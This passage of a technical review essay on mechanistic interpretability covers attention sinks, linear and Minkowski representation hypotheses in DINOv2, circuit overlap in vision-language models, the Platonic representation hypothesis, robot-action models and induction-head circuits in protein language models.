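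Interventions also distinguished the two kinds of sink. Setting a do-nothing sink's value to zero barely changed the final patch vectors, but giving it an ordinary token's value disrupted them. Zeroing a broadcasting sink's value changed the patch vectors a lot, while substituting the value from another image's sink changed them much less. Most of what the broadcasting heads send therefore seems to be the same for every image, which is closer to a fixed bias than to a workspace. The global information that Darcet and colleagues' probes found may still be in the tokens, but these heads do not seem to pass much of it on.

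Registers move the sinks out of the image without eliminating them. In a DINOv2 model with registers, most register sinks were do-nothing sinks, and a smaller group were broadcasting sinks. Fesser and colleagues also trained a different image transformer with gates that can switch off each head. Do-nothing sinks fell from 0.25 per image to zero, as the softmax explanation predicts, but broadcasting sinks rose from 0.09 to 3.80.

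So the do-nothing mechanism transfers from language to images, but not all sinks have the same cause, even among language models. *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (2026) traced the circuit behind GPT-2's sink and noted that other models form sinks without one or another of its components.

Location differs more clearly.

| | Language models | DINOv2 |
|---|---|---|
| Main sinks | First token, in some models also early punctuation | Class token in early layers, background patches later |
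| Position | Mostly fixed | The patches vary with the image |
| Where the large activations begin | Layer 2 of 32 in LLaMA2-7B | About layer 15 of 40 in the largest model |
| Likely reason for the choice | Every later token can see it | It adds little to what its neighbours contain |

The first patch of an image has no such advantage, because every patch can attend to every other. Sun, Chen and colleagues suggest that language models use punctuation because overwriting it loses little meaning. Overwriting a patch of empty sky also loses little, so vision models may use such patches for the same reason. The contrast in depth is not absolute, since *On the Existence and Behavior of Secondary Attention Sinks* (2025) found additional, weaker sinks that arise in the middle layers of language models from 11 families.

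Other image systems confirm that the first position is not special in itself. In the image generator Stable Diffusion 3, *Attention Sinks in Diffusion Transformers* (2026) found that the first token was the strongest sink less than 0.1% of the time. For models that combine images and text, *Mind the Spike* (2026) distinguishes between sinks that come from the image encoder and sinks that form inside the language model. *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen* (2026) removed sinks on image tokens in several such models. The freed attention went to the text sink rather than the relevant object, and the answers hardly changed.

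Evidence outside images and text is limited. *Structure is not mechanism* (Tzanakakis, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) looked for rows of MLP weights that produce unusually large activations in 16 text models and 6 genome models. In GENERator, which generates DNA sequences from left to right, removing such a row seriously damaged the model. Restoring the row's contribution at the start-of-sequence position alone undid almost all of the damage, which resembles the first-token effect in Llama-2. In DNABERT-2, which reads DNA in both directions, the damage depended on an interaction between two rows. Evo2-7B, which is not a pure transformer, had no row above the threshold. These experiments concern activations and prediction error, so sinks in genome models are plausible but not demonstrated.

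*FLUID* (2026) describes a new time-series architecture with a gate meant to suppress attention sinks. The gate reduced the share of attention on early points only from 0.255 to 0.249, which is weak evidence either way. No dedicated study of sinks in protein models seems to exist yet.

### The linear representation hypothesis, stated formally

Sinks concern where information moves. The linear representation hypothesis concerns how a layer stores it. Let a be a token's activation vector, with d numbers. The hypothesis holds if a = zD, where D is a dictionary of c directions of length 1, z is a list of c coefficients, and three conditions are met:

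- Overcomplete: c is much larger than d, so there are far more features than dimensions.
- Nearly orthogonal: |Dᵢ · Dⱼ| ≤ ε for every pair of different directions, where ε is small.
- Sparse: at most k coefficients are not zero, and k is much smaller than c.

This is superposition in formal terms: the directions cannot all be exactly perpendicular, and sparsity keeps the resulting interference low.

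In *Into the Rabbit Hull*, Fel, Wang and colleagues (2025) started from this hypothesis in their study of DINOv2. They used the base model, which represents each image as 261 tokens (256 patches, the class token and four registers) of 768 numbers each. Their sparse autoencoder had 32,000 dictionary entries, of which 8 per token were active on average, and it reconstructed over 88% of the variance. Ordinary autoencoders find different features from run to run, so the researchers required every entry to be a weighted average of real activations, which makes the dictionary more stable.

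Fel and colleagues chose the size of the dictionary and the number of active entries, so the autoencoder could not have failed those two conditions. It could have failed at reconstruction, and explaining 88% of the variance with 8 directions is a good result, although up to an eighth remains unexplained. Near-orthogonality is a more open test, because the training procedure did not require it.

### What fits and what does not

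The dictionary did not do well on that test. Fel and colleagues computed a nearly ideal arrangement of 32,000 directions in 768 dimensions, in which every pair is within about 4 degrees of a right angle. Their dictionary started as random directions and moved away from this ideal during training. Most pairs stayed only weakly aligned, but some entries formed tight clusters.

The clusters correspond to the tasks they are used for. For each of three tasks (classification, outlining objects and estimating depth), the 100 most important entries were more similar to one another than random entries were, and they occupied relatively few dimensions. The top 50 entries for outlining all responded to the borders of objects. Those for depth fell mainly into three groups, which responded to perspective lines, shadows and changes in texture. Such clusters are hard to reconcile with the idea that features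 are spread as far apart as possible.

It is less clear how much of the clustering comes from DINOv2 itself. Fel and colleagues point out that an autoencoder places more entries where the activations vary most. Requiring entries to be averages of real activations may also push them together. A dictionary from an untrained copy of the network would help answer this, because some of the structure may come from the data, as Heap and colleagues suggested for text.

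Some entries pointed in almost exactly opposite directions, such as those for white and black shirts or for vertical and horizontal lines. This violates near-orthogonality as written, but the problem seems minor. The autoencoder allows only positive coefficients, so it would need two opposite entries to represent a single linear feature that can be positive or negative.

Sparsity had exceptions too. Three entries were active across the whole dataset and indicated whether a token was on the left, on the right or at the bottom of the image.

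The strangest entries were what Fel and colleagues call "Elsewhere" features. For categories such as rabbit, fox and cat, one of the three most important entries was active over most of the image but not on the animal. It disappeared when the animal did, so it meant roughly "there is a rabbit, but not in this patch" and was not a background detector. To check this, they hid random parts of each image, using 8,000 versions per explanation, and found that the feature depended most on the animal's own region.

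"Elsewhere" features are consistent with the linear hypothesis, which does not restrict what a direction can represent. But they cause problems for researchers who label a feature by looking at the patches where it is active and assuming that it describes them. In this case, a researcher using that method would wrongly conclude that DINOv2 uses grass to recognise rabbits.

Hundreds of other entries were active only on registers, and just one was active only on the class token. The register entries responded to properties of the whole scene, such as lighting, motion blur and lens distortion. This supports Darcet and colleagues' view that registers store global information, though the evidence comes from inspecting images, not from interventions. The finding is also compatible with Fesser and colleagues' result, because a register could store information about the image while the attention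 heads that use it as a sink copy out something nearly constant.

Finally, Fel and colleagues looked at the tokens without a dictionary. Within one image, a few dimensions captured most of the variation between patches, and the patches formed a smooth cloud whose transitions often followed the outlines of objects. This smooth structure remained when they removed the directions that encoded position, so position alone doesn't explain it. A linear probe could recover a patch's exact location almost perfectly in early layers, but by the last layers the position information had shrunk to a flat, two-dimensional map.

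This rules out position as the full explanation. The finding is still compatible with sparse directions, because neighbouring patches usually show parts of the same thing, so their features should change gradually under almost any theory. It shows that a list of independent directions omits something about how tokens are arranged, but it doesn't identify what is missing.

### The Minkowski alternative

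Fel and colleagues propose that a token is a sum of several mixtures. It might be mostly rabbit in a mixture of animals, mostly brown in a mixture of colors, and mostly fluffy in a mixture of textures. They call the ingredients archetypes. Each mixture is convex, meaning that its weights are never negative and add up to 1, so it always lies within the shape that has the archetypes as corners. Two archetypes give a line segment and three give a triangle. In symbols,

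x = Σᵢ Σⱼ zᵢⱼ aᵢⱼ, with zᵢⱼ ≥ 0 and Σⱼ zᵢⱼ = 1 for each i

where i runs over the few groups of archetypes in use and j over the archetypes within a group. Adding every point of one shape to every point of another gives their Minkowski sum, after which Fel and colleagues named the hypothesis.

The argument from attention is short. Softmax weights are positive and add up to 1, so the output of a single head is a convex mixture of the value vectors. The head's output matrix moves the corners of the shape but leaves the weights as they were. The layer then adds the heads together. The result, for heads h with output matrices Wₕ, is

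y = Σₕ Σⱼ αₕⱼ Wₕvₕⱼ

which is a point in the Minkowski sum of the heads' shapes.

Suppose an attention layer has two heads and a two-dimensional output. After multiplication by each head's output matrix, head A's values are (0, 0) and (4, 0), and head B's are (0, 0) and (0, 2). Head A can produce any point on a horizontal segment and head B any point on a vertical one, so their sum can be any point in a rectangle 4 wide and 2 high. If head A puts 75% of its attention on its second value and head B puts 50% on its second value, the output is (3, 0) + (0, 1) = (3, 1).

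The linear hypothesis describes the same point just as well, as 3 steps along one direction and 1 along another. But it sets no limit on how far a point can lie along a direction, whereas the rectangle ends at 4. If the Minkowski account is right, steering towards a concept should work until the activation reaches the archetype, and steering further should push it outside the range the network normally produces.

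Fel and colleagues prove in general that a researcher cannot determine from one layer's activations alone which mixtures produced them. For example, three heads could also produce the rectangle, two with horizontal segments of length 1 and 3 and one with a vertical segment of length 2. The researcher would also need the attention weights or the activations from earlier layers.

### What the attention argument establishes

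The proof covers only what attention adds to a token, not the whole residual stream, which also contains the output of MLPs, and MLPs do not produce convex mixtures. Nor does it show that a layer has a fixed set of archetypes, because the corners are value vectors, which the network computes from each image and which can differ between images. The proof shows that each attention output is a mixture of one image's values, but it is still a conjecture that tokens are mixtures of concepts such as "rabbit", "brown" and "fluffy".

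The hypothesis also requires that only a few groups be active at a time, whereas every attention head contributes to the sum. Attention sinks might reduce this mismatch, because a head that puts nearly all its attention on a token whose value vector is close to zero adds almost nothing.

Fel and colleagues offer three pieces of evidence, which they describe as preliminary. In the first, straight lines between tokens quickly left the region where real tokens lie, while paths that stepped between similar tokens stayed close to it. This supports the proposal less than it appears to, because any Minkowski sum of convex shapes is itself convex, so a straight line between two of its points never leaves it. The result fits the proposal only if different inputs use different groups of archetypes, which the proposal allows, or if real tokens fill only part of the shape. Paths made of steps between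 real tokens would also stay near the data under many other geometries.

Fel and colleagues also reconstructed each image's tokens as convex mixtures of about 10 archetypes, and matched the sparse autoencoder's accuracy. This is impressive because convex mixtures are restrictive, but the archetypes were specific to each image, while the autoencoder used one dictionary for all images. A few dimensions also capture most of the variation within a single image. The archetypes fell into groups that tended to be active together, as the hypothesis predicts, though the groups were visible only after clustering.

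Fel and colleagues call the proposal a refinement of the linear hypothesis and do not claim to have refuted it. I think that is about right. The near-orthogonality condition looks too strict for DINOv2, but the evidence does not yet favour convex mixtures over other structured alternatives.

### Would it apply equally to language models?

The attention proof holds unchanged for language models because they use the same softmax, output matrices and sum over heads. The one difference is that a token in a text generator can mix its own value only with those of earlier tokens. Each head's shape is therefore a single point for the first token, and the number of possible corners grows with each later token.

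The argument therefore gives no reason to expect a different geometry in vision. Any support it gives for convex mixtures in DINOv2 applies equally to language models, where the linear hypothesis has been the usual assumption. Fel and colleagues do cite work on language models in which categories form shapes with corners. Their argument more specific to DINOv2 is that training against two sets of prototypes should encourage tokens to become mixtures of landmarks. That training objective also has a rough counterpart in text, since a language model learns by assigning probabilities to a fixed vocabulary.

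The attention argument depends on softmax, so it could be tested on the language models that formed no sinks under sigmoid attention. Sigmoid attention without normalisation doesn't require weights to add up to 1, so it doesn't guarantee convex mixtures. If these models' tokens still looked like mixtures of a few archetypes, there would have to be another explanation.

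## Vision-language models: the same task in text and in images

DINOv2 and a language model differ in training data, task and output as well as input type, so a mismatch between their circuits could have several causes. A vision-language model removes most of these differences, because researchers can give one network the same problem as text or as an image and compare the components it uses. If it uses different components for the two versions, there is less reason to expect matching circuits in networks trained separately.

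Comparing the same task in text and in images is an imperfect control. In the common "adapter" design, an image encoder turns the patches into vectors, an adapter maps these into the language model's input space, and a language decoder processes image and text tokens in one sequence. The text and image versions of the task share only the decoder, and the image tokens go through a whole other network before they reach it.

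### Five tasks in two forms

For *Same Task, Different Circuits*, Nikankin, Arad and colleagues built five tasks: counting objects, two-number arithmetic, naming the color of an object from its position, recalling a fact about a person or landmark, and judging whether a scene is happy, sad or neutral. In the counting task, the model receives either a list such as "book tree book cup" or a picture of the objects, followed by a question about how many there are of one kind.

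The study tested Qwen2-7B-VL, Pixtral-12B and Gemma-3-12B. Qwen's decoder began as a text-only model, while Gemma's was trained with images from the start. The models usually did better on text. Qwen, for instance, solved 99.2% of the sums given as text but only 67.6% of those given as images. There were exceptions, such as Pixtral, which counted more accurately in images (66.1%) than in lists (49.3%).

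The team treated each attention head or MLP neuron at a given token position as one component. They estimated each component's importance with a gradient-based approximation to activation patching, then kept the smallest set with a faithfulness above 80% as the circuit. The circuits contained 1% to 20% of all components. Image circuits were usually larger, which the team expected because images have more tokens. Some of the extra size could also come from the method, since Żukowska and colleagues found that gradient-based estimates select unnecessarily large circuits in image transformers.

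### Overlap and exchange

The team measured the overlap J between two circuits in the same way as Żukowska and colleagues, but counted components instead of edges. They then corrected it for chance:

(J − J_random) / (1 − J_random)

Here J_random is the overlap between random circuits of the same sizes. The result is 0 for an overlap no better than chance and 1 for identical circuits. They calculated this separately for the data (the text or image), the query (the question) and the last token, where the model generates its answer. No single word corresponds to a given image patch, so they ignored position for the data.

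| Part | Input in the two versions | Overlap | Faithfulness after exchanging this part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Text or image | About 0% | Falls to the level of random components |
| Query | Nearly the same words | 12% | Stays high |
| Answer | The same last token | 38% | Stays high |

The average overlap was 18%. The low overlap for the query is the most surprising, because the model reads essentially the same question both times. One possible reason is that the query tokens have to collect information from the data tokens, whose vectors differ between the two versions.

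In the exchange, Nikankin and colleagues ran the text task with the query part of the image circuit and the image task with the query part of the text circuit, then did the same for the other parts. This changes which components stay intact but doesn't move activations between the two runs. They conclude that the two circuits use different components to do equivalent work on the query and the answer, but that they do different work on the data.

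The exchange supports that conclusion, but the overlap figures probably understate how much the circuits share. Two searches can select different parts of a model even on the same task, as Żukowska and colleagues found when they repeated theirs. A comparison with random circuits doesn't measure how much of the difference comes from this variation.

The measured overlap also depends on the method. *MultAttnAttrib* (2026) ranked the 1,536 attention heads of one model by how much they help retrieve evidence from text and from images. The two rankings overlapped more under a causal score than under a score based on average attention, and one of the top heads for text could be the worst for images. *Do LLMs and VLMs Share Neurons for Inference?* (2026) found a large overlap between the neurons active in Qwen2.5-VL-7B and in its text-only relative Qwen2.5-Math-7B. This is compatible with the low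 overlap between circuits, because the two models come from the same family and a neuron can be active without affecting the answer.

### Moving late activations to earlier layers

Nikankin and colleagues also compared each image token with the most similar token in the matching text, layer by layer. The similarity grew with depth but became high only after the later tokens had received most of their information from the image.

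This suggested an intervention called back-patching. The team ran the model on an image, recorded the image tokens' activations in a late layer, and ran it again with those activations inserted into an earlier layer. For Gemma on the counting task, the best transfer was from around layer 36 to around layer 5. Accuracy on the image tasks rose by 4.6 percentage points on average, which closed about 32% of the accuracy gap with the text versions. The gains ranged from 0.3 points for factual recall in Qwen to 17.8 for sentiment in Pixtral.

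Back-patching also gives the tokens extra processing, which might help by itself. As a control, the team back-patched text prompts too, and the gain was smaller in roughly 79% of cases. On 3,000 questions from VQAv2, a standard set of questions about images, back-patching raised accuracy by 3.2 to 4.6 points. The team tried many combinations of layers and reported the best, so these gains are probably somewhat inflated. This affects the control less because it compared all the combinations. The control is therefore fairly good evidence that late alignment causes part of the gap, though two thirds of the gap remains unexplained.

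### Text features that respond to images

Templeton and colleagues showed images that activated Claude 3 Sonnet's features for brain science, tourist attractions and transport infrastructure, as well as the one for the Golden Gate Bridge. The autoencoder was trained only on text, so the result shows that the model uses some of the same directions for text and images. Because Claude 3 Sonnet itself accepts images, the result does not show that a text-only model would recognise a photograph.

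A feature that responds to both text and images reveals little about circuits, because the autoencoder read the residual stream halfway through the model, and two different routes could lead to the same direction there. This fits the finding that text and image data are processed differently while later steps are interchangeable. The features were also chosen because they were easy to interpret, so they do not indicate how many of the millions of others respond to images. When the researchers fixed the bridge feature at ten times its maximum, the model's replies described the model as the bridge, but this test used text prompts. A stronger test would trace what activates the feature for text and for images. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) extends one suitable method, which maps how features influence one another, to Gemma-3 with images.

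Not every model aligns images with text features by itself. *Interpretability Transfer from Language to Vision via Sparse Autoencoders* kept the image encoder and language model fixed and trained only the adapter between them. With ordinary training, image tokens fit the dictionary of text features in the later layers of Gemma models, but not in LLaMA-3.1-8B. Training the adapter to make image tokens fit the dictionary roughly tripled how often the most active features matched something in the image. Subtracting or adding a text feature at chosen patches could then remove or replace an object in the model's description, such as changing a running dog to a running cat. This is causal evidence that the language model can use text features to process images, at least after the adapter has been trained this way.

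### The Platonic representation hypothesis

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) makes a more ambitious claim about models that never shared any weights. It proposes that networks trained on different kinds of data are converging on a common statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's cave, where prisoners see only the shadows of real objects. In this analogy, images and text are both shadows of the same world.

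The activations of an image model and a text model have different dimensions, so researchers cannot compare them number by number. Huh and colleagues instead compared which items each model treats as similar. They took 1,024 images from Wikipedia with their captions, and found each image's k nearest neighbours in the vision model and each caption's k nearest neighbours in the language model. The alignment score is the average share of neighbours in common:

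s = (1/n) Σᵢ |Nᵢ(image) ∩ Nᵢ(text)| / k

If three of an image's ten neighbours are also neighbours of its caption, the pair scores 0.3. The score expected by chance in this setup is about 0.01. Better language models aligned more closely with vision models, but the highest score was only 0.16, and Huh and colleagues left open whether that counts as strong alignment.

They also gave a theoretical argument for an idealised case. Suppose a model learns vectors f(a) and f(b) such that

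f(a) · f(b) = log [P(a, b) / (P(a)P(b))] + c

where P(a, b) is the probability that a and b occur close together, and c is a constant. If every event in the world corresponds to exactly one image and exactly one text, these probabilities are the same for both kinds of data. The image model and the text model must then agree on every similarity, up to the constant. Real data breaks this condition, because a caption omits most of what is in a photograph, and a photograph cannot express a belief in free speech. Huh and colleagues acknowledged this and found that more detailed captions increased alignment.

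### Re-tests of the hypothesis

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) found that model size inflates many similarity scores. Wider models score higher on some measures even when their representations are unrelated, and deeper models have more pairs of layers from which to pick the best match. To correct for this, the researchers shuffled the pairing of images and captions, recomputed the scores, and counted only similarity above what the shuffled data produced. The correlation between alignment and language ability then fell from 0.86 to 0.45 for linear CKA, a measure of overall similarity structure, but stayed near 0.85 for shared neighbours. As language ability increased, the models' representations became more similar in which items are neighbours, but not in how far apart the items are.

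Even on nearest neighbours, vision and language models agree only roughly. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) enlarged the collection from 1,024 pairs to 15 million and kept k at 10. The score between vision and language models fell from 0.135 to 0.008, while scores between models of the same kind were much more stable. In a small collection, two models may both match a car with the only other car, but in a large one the vision model can find a car in the same pose while the language model finds a caption about the same make. When k grew in proportion to the collection, the score barely changed, so the two kinds of model do share broad categories. Koepke and colleagues also found that recent language models no longer followed the original trend on reasoning benchmarks.

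In *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026) recovered the trend for newer models by using better captions. The correlation between alignment and score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, was 0.46 with Wikipedia captions and 0.66 with detailed descriptions written by people. Alignment exceeded 0.3 on the cleaner datasets, compared with about 0.5 for two models of the same kind. But these tests again used 1,024 pairs and ten neighbours, so they don't answer Koepke and colleagues' objection about fine detail.

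Scale may not be the main cause of alignment either. In *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (2026), a text encoder with 109 million parameters had an alignment score of 0.184, compared with 0.154 for the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5. The encoder was trained to predict representations instead of the next word, using text that came from web images.

Gideoni, Gelberg and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Representational Misalignment Induces Vision-Language Model Failures*, argue that scale will not close the gap, because the data differ. They proved that an exact linear map from one set of concept vectors to another exists only if every linear relation in the first also holds in the second. They also tested models on analogies such as "Paris is to France as London is to the UK". The right answer was among the ten nearest concepts more than 75% of the time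 for every text embedding model, but less than 45% for every vision model. Many of these concepts, such as countries, are hard to photograph, so the test favours text. The theorem also rules out only an exact map, and adapters in working vision-language models are often linear, so an approximate map can be good enough for many tasks.

### Similar representations, different computation

Even perfect alignment would not show that two networks compute in the same way. Suppose one network calculates 7 × 8 by repeated addition and another looks it up in a stored table. If both represent 56 with the same vector, they align perfectly at that layer, even though different circuits produced the vector. Later layers may also use it differently.

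Networks can also behave the same way while their representations differ. Suppose a layer outputs two numbers, a and b, and the next layer adds them. Multiplying a by 10, and having the next layer divide it by 10 before adding, leaves every answer unchanged. But distances between inputs, measured in the first layer's output, now depend mostly on a, so the inputs' nearest neighbours can change. Koepke and colleagues cite two studies from 2025 in which networks remained compatible in function although their representations were misaligned.

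The Platonic results are therefore evidence about geometry, and perhaps about kinds of feature, but not about circuits. The exchange experiment is more informative about circuits because it intervenes on the components. However, it shows only that two sets of components can do the same job, possibly by different steps.

### When the output is movement

Vision-language-action models take camera images and a written instruction, and output robot movements instead of text. Most start from a trained vision-language model, so they can be used to test whether that model's language mechanisms remain after training for robot control.

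In *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025) interpreted MLP neurons by passing their output weights through the final layer, much as the logit lens does with activations. In the robot model π0, neurons with a recognisable meaning were about as common as in the vision-language model it came from, and training on actions had repurposed less than 25% of neurons. In simulations with another model, OpenVLA, they activated groups of neurons associated with "fast" or "slow". Activating the "fast" groups moved the robot's gripper 27.73% further on average than activating the "slow" ones. Some language features therefore survive and still affect behaviour, even though the model now outputs only actions.

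In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, Wulff and Cangelosi (2026) studied the modules that generate movements in π0.5 and GR00T N1.7 by altering the instructions and patching in activations from the original ones. Reversing a direction, such as "left" for "right", or leaving the instruction empty affected both models strongly, while asking for an absent object had comparatively little effect. The effects were concentrated in GR00T's early layers that receive information from the backbone, but in π0.5 they were spread over the earliest layers and some later ones. A faster, gradient-based version of patching agreed closely with full patching in GR00T but not in π0.5.

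Wulff and Cangelosi show that language affects the robot's movements and where it does so, but not whether the original language circuits survive robot training. They patched the action modules rather than the vision-language backbone, and they measured changes relative to a recorded demonstration, not whether the robot followed the altered instruction. Testing survival would require finding a language circuit in the backbone before robot training and checking whether the same components still do the same job afterwards.

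## Protein language models: how repeats are detected

A protein language model shares no weights or training data with a text model, but both are usually transformers. If they learn the same circuit, the likely cause is the architecture or some property that proteins and texts share. Induction heads are a natural circuit to look for because Trott considered them good candidates for generalisation, and because proteins, like texts, often contain repeats.

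### How an induction head copies

Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, discovered induction heads in small transformers with two attention layers and no MLPs. Suppose a text contains the tokens A B, and A later appears again. The model predicts B in three steps:

1. In the first layer, a previous-token head attends from B to the A before it, and adds to B's residual stream the information that its predecessor was A.
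2. In the second layer, an induction head computes a query from the later A. This query matches the keys of tokens whose predecessor was A, so the head attends to B.
3. The head copies B's value to the later A, which raises the score of B as the next token.

When a sequence contains A followed by B, and A appears again later, the head attends strongly from the later A back to B and then raises B's score. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) explains that this mechanism needs two layers because B and the later A share no information at the start.

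Elhage and colleagues tested the heads on random tokens repeated three times. The heads still found the matches, so they do not depend on which words usually follow each other. When there is no match, they attend to the first token and do almost nothing, which makes that token an attention sink.

The weights of large models with MLPs are much harder to analyze. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) therefore defines induction heads by their copying behaviour. It argues that these heads also contribute to in-context learning in general, meaning a model's ability to pick up a pattern from its input without a change in its weights.

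Later work confirms that the two kinds of head form in successive layers, but finds a larger role for other components. *Gaussian Match-and-Copy* (2026) followed a small model through training. Between steps 120 and 200, as the model's error dropped, heads in the first layer became previous-token heads and heads in the second became induction heads. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) found induction heads in all eight small text models it tested. In Pythia-70M, however, removing the top induction head lowered the copying score by 1.41, while removing the MLP in the same layer lowered it by 2.16. Barez and colleagues now describe induction as a computation spread over many features, with individual heads as only one part.

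### Why proteins contain repeats

A protein is a chain of amino acids, which come in 20 standard kinds, each written as its own letter. The protein models discussed here learn by predicting hidden amino acids from the rest of the chain, on both sides.

Many proteins contain the same segment twice or more. These repeats can arise when two similar chromosomes line up incorrectly and exchange pieces of unequal length, which duplicates a stretch of DNA. One copy can keep the original function while the other accumulates mutations. Recent copies may therefore be identical, while older ones often match only approximately.

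Kantroo, Wagner and Machta (2025) showed in *In-Context Learning can distort the relationship between sequence likelihoods and biological fitness* that protein models use these repeats. When they doubled a random sequence, the transformer ESM2 predicted every hidden amino acid with near certainty. Its predictions became uncertain again when they also hid the matching position in the other copy, but not when they hid a different position. ESM2 even copied amino acids to which it would otherwise have given a low probability. At one position it favoured large, water-repelling amino acids such as tryptophan, but it predicted the electrically charged lysine when they put lysine at the matching position.

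Models with other architectures copied repeats less well. CARP, a convolutional protein model, reached this level of confidence only for repeats shorter than about 70 amino acids. LC-PLM, which uses the attention-free Mamba architecture, did not reach it even when a segment of five to nine amino acids appeared 32 times. Attention therefore seems to help with copying from long repeats, though these models also differ in other ways.

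### Finding the circuit

Kantroo and colleagues changed only the inputs, and noted that the circuit might differ from the one in text models. Pomerants and colleagues looked for the circuit itself, in work presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026. They examined the open 1.4-billion-parameter version of ESM-3 and the 600-million-parameter ESM-C. ESM-C was trained only on sequences, while ESM-3 was also trained on protein structures and descriptions of function. The researchers gave both models only sequences.

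The researchers analyzed three kinds of repeat. Each synthetic sequence had 200 random amino acids, including two identical copies of a segment 10 to 30 amino acids long. The other two kinds came from natural proteins and had either identical copies or approximate ones, which differed by substitutions at up to half of their positions. In the approximate repeats, the hidden amino acid was the same in both copies but was next to a substitution. The table gives percentage accuracy for these three kinds and a fourth, which the researchers tested but did not analyze further.

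| Repeat | ESM-3 | ESM-C |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic, identical | 99.8 | 99.9 |
| Natural, identical | 99.0 | 99.4 |
| Natural, with substitutions | 79.0 | 79.7 |
| Natural, with insertions or deletions too | 42.9 | 48.1 |

To find the circuits by patching, the researchers needed an altered input without the repeat. They built it with BLOSUM62, a table that scores how readily one amino acid replaces another in evolution. They left the copy with the hidden position as it was, and replaced every amino acid in the other copy with its highest-scoring substitute. This is one of their examples:

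| Segment | Sequence |
|---|---|
| Copy with the hidden position | RLRHQLSFYG_PFALG |
| Other copy | KLRHQLSFYGVAFALG |
| Other copy after alteration | RIKYEIAYFAISYSIA |

The two original copies differ at only two of the 16 positions, the first and the one just after the hidden amino acid. The correct answer is V (valine), which the alteration changes to I (isoleucine), a chemically similar amino acid. The altered segment no longer matches letter by letter but keeps similar chemistry, so the comparison mostly isolates the exact match. The researchers also tried shuffling the segment, masking it, and using the least likely substitutes. The same core components appeared with every method, and BLOSUM62 gave the smallest circuits.

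Pomerants and colleagues ranked components by a gradient-based approximation to patching and added them in order until faithfulness reached 85%. ESM-3 needed about 14% of its components for identical repeats and 17% for approximate ones. ESM-C needed about 25% for every kind of repeat.

These percentages understate the circuits' size because a whole MLP counts as one component, the same as a single attention head. The ESM-3 circuit for approximate repeats contained about 158 of the 1,152 heads but 46 of the 48 MLPs. But keeping about 3% of the neurons in each of those MLP layers preserved most of the circuit's performance, compared with 7% in ESM-C.

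The team then ran each circuit on the other kinds of repeat. In ESM-3, the circuit for approximate repeats did better on identical repeats than the circuits found specifically for them, while the circuits for identical repeats did not fully work on approximate ones. The approximate-repeat circuit was larger, which might explain part of this. But it was also the only one that generalised well in ESM-C, where all three circuits were about the same size. The models therefore seem to have one core mechanism for all repeats, plus extra components that help when the copies differ.

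### The three phases

The researchers inferred three phases of computation from averages over many proteins. The valine example illustrates how these phases would work on a single sequence.

In the early layers, many heads attend to positions at a fixed distance, such as one or two places to the left or right. They can bring information about G, Y and F on the left, and P and F on the right, to the hidden position. The same heads bring information about G, Y, F, A and F to the V in the other copy. The two positions then have similar vectors, even though P and A differ. Neurons that respond to groups of similar amino acids also contribute at this stage. For example, a neuron can respond similarly to the R and K at the start of the two copies because both are positively charged.

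Several neighbours are necessary because there are only 20 amino acids. In a random sequence of 200, a given amino acid appears about 10 times, so one matching neighbour narrows down the position very little. A given pair of adjacent amino acids appears by chance about 200 / 20² = 0.5 times, and a given triple about 200 / 20³ = 0.025 times, so three matching neighbours are usually enough in a random sequence. A text model can often rely on one because its vocabulary has many thousands of tokens.

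In the middle layers, induction heads attend from the hidden position to the V and copy it. The logit lens showed that these heads were the first group of components to raise the score of the correct amino acid. In the same layers, some neurons that are more active within repeats lowered that score.

In the late layers, MLPs adjust the final probabilities, with a smaller contribution from heads biased toward particular amino acids. The last MLP in ESM-3 lowered the probability of the correct answer, a pattern researchers have also found in text models. In ESM-C, however, the last MLPs raised it.

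### What matches language models and what is biological

Pomerants and colleagues classified only the heads that appeared in at least four of five circuit searches with different data. They measured properties such as where each head attends and what it promotes, then used a clustering algorithm to sort the heads into three groups. They grouped the neurons by matching each one to the set of amino acids or positions that it best distinguishes from the rest.

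| Component | What it does or responds to | Heads in ESM-3 / ESM-C | Known from text models? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed-offset heads | Attend a set distance to the left or right | 99 / 62 | Yes, including previous-token heads |
| Induction heads | Attend to the matching position in the other copy and copy it | 7 / 12 | Yes |
| Repetition neurons | More active inside repeats | – | Yes |
| Amino-acid-biased heads | Attend mostly to certain amino acids | 43 / 28 | No, specific to protein data |
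| Amino-acid neurons | Respond to one amino acid | – | No, specific to protein data |
| Similarity neurons | Respond to a group of similar amino acids | – | No, specific to protein data |

Induction heads in ESM-3 had an average score of 0.65, while the other two groups of heads stayed below 0.05. The score averages how much a head attends between matching positions and how strongly it promotes the amino acid it attends to most. For text models, *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning* (2025) recommends using only the attention measure, because copying ability is spread over nearly all heads. *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) counted 13 to 15 induction heads in ordinary text models with 1.7 billion parameters. It counted every head above a cutoff score, whereas the protein study sorted heads by clustering, so the comparison supports only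 the conclusion that induction heads are a small minority in both domains.

The protein heads do the same general job as text heads, but they attend to a different place. In the sequence A B ... A, a text head matches the current A to the earlier one and attends to the token after it, B. In a protein, the current amino acid is hidden, so the head has to match the surrounding amino acids and attend to the corresponding position in the other copy of the repeat. It can use amino acids on both sides, whereas a text generator has only the tokens on the left.

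The induction heads' connections to other components only partly match those in text models. In the original two-layer text models, a previous-token head directly supplies the information the induction head needs. In ESM-3, MLPs had somewhat stronger connections into induction heads on average (2.02 on the study's scale) than fixed-offset heads did (1.56). This may not be a real difference between the domains, since the original text models had no MLPs and *Reading Without a Reader* found that MLPs matter for copying in text as well. Counting layers from 0, the induction heads lie between layers 23 and 42 of 48 in ESM-3, and between layers 12 and 35 of 36 in ESM-C.

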